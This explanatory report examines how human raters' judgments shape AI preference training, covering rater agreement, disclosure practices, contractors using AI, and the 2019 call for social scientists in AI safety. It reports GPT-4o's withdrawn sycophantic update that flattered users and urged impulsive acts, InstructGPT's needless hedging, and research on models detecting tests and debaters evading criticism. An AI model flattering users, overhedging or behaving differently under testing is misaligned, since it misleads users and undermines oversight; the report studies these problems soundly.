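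Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor compared with similar recent work, including OpenAI's. With so few pairs, the true rate could be between about 58% and 68%. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% is also not directly comparable, because it measures agreement among raters rather than between raters and researchers.

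Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained on the workers' labels. Its greater consistency could explain this, as it did for Goldberg's formulas, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Consistency did not stop the reward model from favoring fluent mistakes. In the better of two answers in one test, the assistant admitted that it did not know how US presidential elections work. The worse answer was detailed and sounded well informed, but it gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win as 250. The reward model strongly preferred the worse answer. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

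The workers' labels probably contributed to this weakness. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

Per-task pay may have discouraged such checks. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But about 80% of their data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced data much faster and are usually paid per task.

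### What companies did with close calls

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its model Llama 2. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how much better their choice was. *Llama 2* (2023) includes the accuracy of the resulting reward model on new comparisons about helpfulness:

| Rater's description of the chosen answer | Choices the reward model predicted |
|---|---|
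| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Meta also found that raters agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. A rater's stated strength of preference therefore contains real information, and Meta used it in training. For a label that prefers A to B, the penalty became

$$\text{penalty} = \ln\left(1+\exp\left(-(r_A-r_B-m)\right)\right)$$

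where the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the two rewards apart when the rater was sure, and mostly leaves them alone when the rater was not.

For Llama 3, Meta stopped training on weak preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using only pairs in which the rater had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". Anthropic had already excluded the weakest preferences in 2022.

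The psychology experiments give a good reason to exclude close pairs, because position and wording influence choices most when two options are nearly equal. But the reward model is then trained on few close pairs, which become more common as models improve. Bai and colleagues likewise expected very good answers to be harder to tell apart.

Meta also left out comparisons in which a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would find safer answers better. This would remove careless mistakes, but if raters often disagreed with Meta about when a cautious answer is worth having, it would remove the evidence of that too.

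### Instructions that every rater reads

OpenAI first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how someone might use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violence. Survey researchers would recommend the same change for a question that people can't really answer.

OpenAI also told raters to reward humility, and InstructGPT learned to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it first answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible. If so, hiring more raters would not have reduced the hedging, because they would all have received the same instruction.

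Raters also put helpfulness to the user first in training, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explain that making a model refuse harmful requests raised difficult design questions, which they left for later. Even when raters followed the training instructions perfectly, their labels therefore fell short of the company's own standard.

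### What later documents leave out

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Chalkidis graded how fully the documents answered ten questions about each model, such as how the company prepared its raters and whether it filtered their labels, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information).

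OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta started with detailed papers, but the information in later releases "substantially declined or stopped". OpenAI gave no further details about its raters after InstructGPT. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic mentions companies that manage its data workers and lists the workers' tasks, such as choosing between outputs and searching for safety weaknesses. Google refers to a set of best practices for Gemini without describing how it screened or trained raters. In its document for Llama 4, Meta mentions vendors and little else.

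One person assigned all the grades, and another reader might have been more generous. The decline is still easy to confirm, because the later documents leave out facts that the early papers include, such as the number of raters, their countries and their education.

Chalkidis considers several possible reasons why companies disclose little about their feedback methods. They may want to protect a competitive advantage or prefer to write about new abilities. Their methods may have changed too little to seem worth describing, or they may have replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from models. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how the companies used human labels, or whether they used any.

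Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the leak, contractors first write down what the user was trying to do, then criticise several possible replies and score each from one to seven. Writing down the user's aim is a sensible precaution, since InstructGPT's raters could easily have misread what customers wanted. The contractors also see a summary of the user's past conversations, context that InstructGPT's raters lacked in 2022.

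### Which measures companies have documented

The table compares what research suggests with the companies' main accounts of how they collected preference labels and with the leaked material on Project Lily. "Not done" means the company said it mostly left the measure out. "Not disclosed" means these accounts don't mention the measure, so the company may or may not use it.

| Problem | Measure that research suggests | What companies have documented | Is psychology the stated reason? |
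|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Session limits and breaks | Not disclosed. Anthropic did invite workers to leave tasks that involved upsetting material (2022). | No |
| Anchoring and order | Random order of answers and tasks | Not disclosed. | No reason given |
| Disagreement | Several raters for each pair | Mostly not done at OpenAI (2022). Anthropic and Meta compared some labels to measure agreement. | No. OpenAI's reason was cost. |
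| Disagreement within one rater | Repeated pairs | Not disclosed. | No reason given |
| Expertise | Matching raters to subjects | Partly done. OpenAI generally told raters to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for (2022). | No |
| Persuadability | Time and tools for checking facts | Mostly not done at Anthropic (2022). Project Lily's raters reportedly flag only obvious errors (2026). | No |

If a company doesn't mention randomizing the order of answers, that is weak evidence that it doesn't do so. Putting answers on the left or right at random takes very little programming, and a researcher might not think it worth mentioning. Microsoft showed Bing's labellers pages in random order, so random ordering is practical on a large scale.

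Session limits add expense or delay, and the vendor that employs the raters often controls their hours. A developer that buys labels through a vendor may not know how long each rater had been working, and without that information it can't correct for fatigue.

OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so it could measure agreement on a sample but could not tell which of the other labels a second person would have disputed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that more labels per comparison would reveal where raters disagree, and that following the average rater may be wrong when an answer mainly affects a minority group.

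OpenAI's rule that raters could skip what they didn't understand also had gaps. Raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they couldn't read. And the rule works only if raters recognise the limits of their knowledge. Kahneman and Klein found that even professionals have difficulty doing this.

Of these papers, the one by Bai and colleagues comes closest to citing a theory of judgment. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checks. Averaging would not remove most workers' shared preference for confident answers, and Anthropic's workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

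Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels. This is a psychological question, but they didn't connect it with the decades of research on how the wording of a question changes people's answers.

### How users' approval helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

The fullest public account of how a company weighs different human judgments concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and then withdrew. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

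OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

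A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs signal:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. The main signal scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point above one that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the agreeing answer's overall lead is $3w-1$. When $w$ is 0.2, the correcting answer is ahead by 0.4 points. When $w$ is 0.4, the agreeing answer is ahead by 0.2 points, so training rewards agreement even though neither signal has changed.

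Users who press a thumbs button differ from paid raters in ways that could encourage flattery. They judge a reply to their own question, often about their own lives, and nobody asks them to consider whether the reply is true. Chatbot Arena's voters, who also judge answers to their own questions, strongly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken claims.

Users also rate responses before they know how the advice will turn out. A user told that their plan to resign is brave may be grateful that evening but regret resigning a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

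OpenAI's checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. It tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These users seemed to like the update. If the extra reward had taught the model to please users at the expense of honesty, a test of whether users liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem. InstructGPT's main evaluation had a similar weakness.

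The automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Sharma and colleagues had published evidence in 2023 that preference data can reward flattery, so the main failure was in not applying existing research to the launch decision.

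### What the testers noticed

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to look for anything that seems wrong, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that the update "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

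A vague complaint from testers would have been hard to interpret at the time, even though the testers look obviously right in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. It adds that odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 updates have a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of these and about 27 of the 90 good ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 23% chance (8 in 35) of having a serious problem. That is too low to justify cancelling every such update, but it is more than twice the average risk and high enough to justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI could have used those days to see how the model responded to users who were plainly wrong.

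Whether testers deserve more trust depends on their track record. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so testers had few chances to learn which of their impressions mattered. Their main advantage was judging the model by OpenAI's written standards rather than by whether it pleased them, which made their mistakes less likely to match those in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

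OpenAI's explanation is also limited evidence. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions. A few days later it committed to changing how it decides on launches. Problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations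 with each update.

These are sensible responses to persuadability because they treat users' approval as evidence that can be wrong. OpenAI presents them as lessons from its own mistake, not as applications of research on judgment. Outsiders can verify some of them, such as the notes that accompany an update, but only OpenAI knows how often testers' doubts have stopped an update.

OpenAI appears to have continued trying to reduce sycophancy. Chalkidis found a statement in GPT-5's documentation that OpenAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic. Cox reported that, more than a year after the failed update, Project Lily's contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Cox also noted lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

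Asking raters to look for sycophancy should help, but they won't catch all of it, since the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues overlooked many of the endorsements that experts found. OpenAI's raters may do better with training, but if they don't, a model could learn to avoid obvious flattery and keep the kind that raters overlook.

### Raters who used AI or chose at random

Raters' own accounts suggest that some of the work doesn't go the way the companies' documents say it should. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor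 had felt no joy in the job and wanted "a little boost".

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, which is about right for a single person. If careful raters choose the better answer 73% of the time and one rater in 100 always does the opposite of what a careful rater would, the overall figure falls to about 72.5%. If that one rater clicks at random instead, the figure falls half as much. But if most comparisons have only one rater, as at OpenAI in 2022, nobody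 else's label will contradict the bad ones.

Raters who use AI could distort the data more than raters who click at random, because people who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose raters are evenly split between preferring long and short answers, and a chatbot prefers the long one 80% of the time. If 10% of raters copy the chatbot, long answers will win 53% of comparisons, however many labels the developer collects. The developer would also be paying human rates for labels with an AI's biases, which defeats the purpose of collecting both human and AI labels.

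*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper on paying and monitoring raters, assumes that raters who know nobody is checking will save effort by giving random labels. Cox's interviews suggest that this is too simple, because raters can also save effort by pasting the task into a chatbot, and the resulting labels are not random. They may even look unusually consistent, so a check that measures agreement could reward them.

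### Reviewers who look for AI use

OpenAI's projects use a second layer of contractors to review the raters' work. A leaked document tells these reviewers not to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs of AI use they look for include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar.

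A fast choice can reflect either carelessness or a clear preference. Kaufmann and colleagues used fast choices as evidence of a clear preference, and someone who knows a subject may spot the better answer at once. A rater who learns that speed looks suspicious might wait before submitting, which would make response times useless for detecting either one.

Reviewers also have no obvious way to find out whether their suspicions were right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use AI. If reviewers catch 40 of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the other raters, they will suspect about 88 people, more than half of them innocent. Mercor's promise to confirm a case before removing someone is therefore very important, but confirming it must be difficult when detection software is unreliable.

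The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. This is understandable, but an honest rater with a repetitive style then can't learn what to change. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example in the projects' chat channels and ask whether it looks like AI. The usual answer is yes, which may be because AI use is common or because people have become quick to suspect it.

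### Hours, pay and guidance

Working conditions vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* relays a Project Lily reviewer's account of "very rote" work that paid more than $50 an hour. The reviewer also said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Changing guidelines are a particular problem for training data, because labels from different months may disagree even though both raters followed their instructions. Unless the developer records which version of the guidelines each rater used, it can't distinguish these disagreements from differences in taste.

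*Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports long hours, chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals among people who train AI through Uber's new contracting business. Well-paid people can still have poor schedules, so a developer can't assume that expensive labels come from rested people. The Bing records suggest that the time of day and the length of a session can both matter, at least when people score items one at a time.

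AFP reports that a group representing data labellers in Kenya wants a code of conduct that would guarantee fair pay, psychological support for people who see harmful material, and the right to take breaks. Most labellers work as freelancers or on short contracts, without the protections that employees have. The demand for breaks suggests that at least some labellers can't count on getting them, though it doesn't show how long they work without one.

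Raters who evaluated and rewrote AI answers for Google's Gemini models have had a long dispute with GlobalLogic, the contractor that hired them. More than 200 of them lost their jobs in September 2025. PhoneArena's *Google's contractor layoffs reveal the messy human side of the AI boom* reports that many of these "super raters" had master's degrees or doctorates. GlobalLogic evidently recruited educated people, but their degrees don't show whether anyone matched them with subjects they knew.

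HR Grapevine (2025), drawing on WIRED's reporting, adds that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was developing AI to automate the rating. Workers also alleged that the company banned the use of internal social channels after some staff began to organise a union. One worker said the channels had helped remote staff feel "less robotic and more human".

Losing such channels could affect the labels as well as morale. In 2022, OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic invited its chosen workers to one where they could report problems. A rater who can't ask what an instruction means has to guess, and different raters will guess differently. In a shared room, one confident but mistaken reply can mislead everybody who reads it. Developers are still better off with the room, because they can see the mistaken reply and correct it.

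### How far these accounts can be generalised

Cox's report on dismissals relies on three contractors working for OpenAI and one who had worked for several companies, while one of the leaked documents indicates that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 people. The sources were not a random sample. Both of Cox's articles invite raters to get in touch, and people with a grievance are more likely to reply. All four spoke anonymously, and at least the three on OpenAI's projects were not allowed to talk to the press, a ban that would discourage contented workers most.

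The survey that helped the union recruit Google's raters probably has a similar bias, because people unhappy with their pay have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. News reports also repeat one another. Several articles about Project Lily contain the same reviewer's remarks, so they should count as one account.

Leaked instructions are stronger evidence than interviews on some points. A rule against using AI applies to everyone on a project, not just those who spoke to a journalist. It also shows that the company or its vendor considered the problem common enough to need a rule, though it can't show how many people break it.

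Vendors could use an anonymous survey to estimate how many raters have ever used AI to choose a label. Each rater would toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it landed on heads, and otherwise answer truthfully. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission or the result of the coin toss, which would protect raters who answer honestly. If 54% of 1,000 randomly chosen raters said yes, about 8% had probably used AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 14%. The same survey could ask about hours, unclear instructions and tasks outside raters' knowledge, and the vendor could compare the answers with how consistently each group of raters labels repeated pairs.

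## The call for social scientists in AI safety and what followed

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, called for help from people who study human judgment. OpenAI published it in February 2019, three years before InstructGPT. Company documents nevertheless rarely give psychology as a reason for how developers collect labels.

### Why the argument called for experiments on people

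Irving and Askell started with a plan to teach a model human values by asking people many questions. If people always answered accurately, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have biases, and some questions need more knowledge or time than anyone has. Irving and Askell therefore wanted models to learn the answers people would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Nobody can observe those answers directly. How close a training method gets to them depends on how real people reason, which researchers have to test by experiment.

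Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in their place. Two human debaters, one of them lying, would each try to convince a human judge. The question would need a known correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and some facts that the judge could check.

They had tried this informally. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But the judge could also expose the liar by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people are slow to invent details. A language model might invent them quickly, so a method that works with human debaters could fail with AI ones.

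In another trial, about computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The researchers then ran a debate on a different question and let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side.

Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only above some threshold of ability, and they mentioned a parallel in voting. If 25 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time. Irving and Askell warned that the threshold for debate might vary widely from question to question, so someone who judges physics debates well might be below it in medical ethics.

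They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who had for years predicted world events better than many professionals. They also expected findings about judges to stay useful when training methods changed: "The algorithms may change; humans will not."

### What OpenAI did next

When *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* came out, OpenAI announced that it planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. It had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and its researchers continued to meet the organisers.

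There is little public record of what followed. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of a "Reflection-Humans" team at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Ouyang later became the lead author of the InstructGPT paper and, according to Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), has a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Stanford. At least one person with the right training therefore worked on the problem, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI hired Ouyang because of the 2019 plan or how many others it hired.

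The team first planned a conventional experiment that would show debates to many Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate or only one explanation. But the workers hurried, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate often reached the wrong answer. The team then stopped making statistical comparisons and tested its ideas mostly on its own members and contractors. It now aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

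A target that high is much quicker to test than a small difference between formats. If judges are right 75% of the time after one explanation and 80% after a debate, an experimenter needs about 1,100 judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if judges get five of the first ten debates wrong, the format almost certainly falls short of 90%, because a format that met the target would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. Testing against a high target is a sensible way to discard bad designs, but it provides little information about how ordinary raters judge, which is what the paper had called on social scientists to find out.

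### Who the call was for

*Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, an essay by a computational cognitive scientist, argues that readers interpreted the 2019 title too broadly. OpenAI seemed to want people with roughly a doctorate's worth of experience running experiments who could also program and work with machine-learning researchers. The essay estimates that such jobs came up at most twice a year. There were no openings for an economist with a master's degree and no programming experience.

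The estimate is one person's impression, but the author had this background and had spent years looking for ways to use it. The author also found the proposed experiments unappealing because they required people to imitate AI systems as closely as possible, and the author had gone into psychology to understand people.

Another objection came from a social scientist who commented on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* that the plan "looks a lot more like cognitive science". The commenter argued that the plan treated human values as common to the whole species, whereas anthropologists and sociologists study how values depend on place and history. Irving and Askell had acknowledged that values differ between cultures, but chose to begin with one person because that case was hard enough.

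### Cognitive science at Google DeepMind

Irving moved to DeepMind, which later advertised a job much like the one described in 2019. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* invited cognitive scientists to lead experiments with people alone or with people and models together, and did not require machine learning experience. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues are the clearest published example of this research at DeepMind.

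Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also draws on research into how people use AI advice. It warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, and cites studies of reliance on machines going back to 1994. Google DeepMind also expects a well-designed combination of person and AI to outperform either alone. The works cited for this include a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two. This finding doesn't rule out better results from well-designed combinations, but the company's expectation is more optimistic than the average result. The document is a research plan, so it does not establish how Google's raters worked on any released model.

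### The questions AISI wants answered

Irving is now chief scientist at AISI, which launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. For *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. It credits the 2019 paper with inspiring the cognitive science section's questions about human error, which concern raters who know less than the model they are judging.

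One is whether training should give more weight to confident raters. If raters err independently and their stated confidence $p$ is accurate, the best weight for each vote is

$$w = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Suppose one rater is 90% sure that answer A is better, and two others are each 60% sure that B is. The vote for A has a weight of 2.2 and the two votes for B have a combined weight of 0.8, so A wins, and the probability that it is the better answer is 80%. But if the confident rater is right only 60% of the time, that probability is 40%, and a simple majority vote would have been better. Raters who never learn the outcome have little chance to correct their confidence. The agenda therefore also includes the option of giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, which requires some questions with known answers.

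AISI also asks whether pooling several raters' answers would help, and whether raters should discuss a question before they answer. It cites evidence that discussion can make groups much more accurate. Discussion also makes the raters' errors less independent, so an experiment should record each rater's answer before and after discussion.

Giving raters more time to reflect could improve each label but would reduce the number of labels. Suppose quick labels have a shared bias of 4 points and noise of 20 points, and taking twice as long halves the bias but leaves the noise unchanged. The formula for mean squared error then gives these results for the same total working time:

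| Labels collected | Typical error, quick labels | Typical error, slow labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 quick or 5 slow | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 100 quick or 50 slow | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Slow labels become the better choice once there is time to collect about 33 quick ones. Since a reward model learns from many thousands of labels, reflection could be worth the extra time if it reduces bias, but nobody has measured how much it does. AISI adds that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, because further thought is unlikely to change the result, and asks whether raters judging AI outputs do this.

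Some questions go back to OpenAI's 2019 team, where Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could escape criticism by claiming to have meant something else. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of the opponent that cannot confer and shows the judge any contradictions. AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use cross-examination, and it asks researchers to test whether it helps. A test with human debaters would have to approximate the method, because people can't be copied.

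### Which projects received money

More than 800 groups applied to the Alignment Project's first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and awards in fields such as cognitive science.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Three of them are about an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of rules and incentives, and more predictable training. The second comes closest to the agenda's questions because it models how an AI system adapts to users' preferences, but it does not test raters. A team at the ELLIS Institute is studying whether models can tell that someone is testing them.

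None of these eight projects examines confidence weighting, pooling, discussion or time to reflect, but this is weak evidence about the other 52. If ten of the 60 projects did examine these topics, a random sample of eight would include none of the ten about one time in five. The eight were also not all chosen at random, since AISI picked its three examples to show the range of fields.

AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

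### Five bottlenecks and a "limited role"

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgment, such as a choice that depends on the order of the answers.
- Plural and contested values, which leave careful raters in disagreement.
- Limited attention and throughput. AI systems produce more behaviour than people can check, and people check less well as they go on.
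- Limited counterfactual reasoning, or difficulty in working out what would have happened if something had been different. A reviewer approving an agent's plan may need to judge what a different plan would have led to.
- Expertise-limited verification, where the overseer lacks the knowledge to tell whether the work is right.

Easing one bottleneck can worsen another. If reviewers get an hour to verify each difficult answer, they can check fewer answers. Filtering out dissenting raters makes labels more consistent but hides disagreements about values. Experiments on raters have examined counterfactual reasoning less than the other bottlenecks. In most of these experiments, people judge whether an answer is good or correct, not what would have happened if a different answer had been given.

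In their workshop proposal for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris and colleagues write that cognitive science has had a "limited role" in how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Two of the five organisers work at AISI, which may give them a better view of the companies than most academics have. But the organisers were also recruiting cognitive scientists to the subject, and the works they cite for this claim date from 2017, 2019 and 2023, so they can't show what companies have done since. The claim fits the published record, but most of what companies do isn't published.

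### Explanations for slow uptake

Disciplinary habit is part of the answer. Irving and Askell observed in 2019 that most AI safety researchers specialised in machine learning, which does not prepare them to run experiments on people. Hiring may have reinforced this. An applicant for a DeepMind job running human experiments told the cognitive scientist who wrote the essay on careers that the early stages of hiring covered neural networks and coding but not research on people. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because a cognitive psychologist led the InstructGPT paper, which still called for research on instructions and interfaces without drawing on what survey researchers already knew.

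Cost and speed are the best-supported explanations. OpenAI's team named speed as a reason for giving up statistical comparisons, and OpenAI later cited cost as its reason for having only one rater label most comparisons. A controlled experiment can take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Cost and speed explain the lack of large experiments better than they explain any lack of precautions that take little time or money, such as random ordering or repeated pairs.

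Companies may be taking those precautions without mentioning them, so it's hard to know how slow uptake has been. Commercial secrecy probably slows research too, since academics can't look for fatigue or anchoring in records they don't have. Shi and colleagues withheld their human ratings for a different reason, to protect the raters' anonymity, and acknowledge that this makes their results harder for other researchers to reproduce.

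Developers also have reason to doubt that laboratory findings will transfer. The ego depletion effect nearly vanished when many laboratories tested it together, and few of the classic experiments involved reading long texts. A reader commenting on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* raised a further doubt about experiments that use people as stand-ins for AI debaters. The reader argued that AI systems will have different strengths from people, so the best debate format for people may not be the best for AI. These doubts justify testing a finding before relying on it, but they are a weaker reason to ignore anchoring, which has replicated well.

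With AI feedback, a model now makes many of the comparisons, which could make research on raters seem less urgent. That change can't explain any neglect of the research in the early years, when models such as InstructGPT depended on human labels. People also still have to make some of the hardest judgments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most scalable oversight methods assume one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly, even though experts will disagree about some of them.
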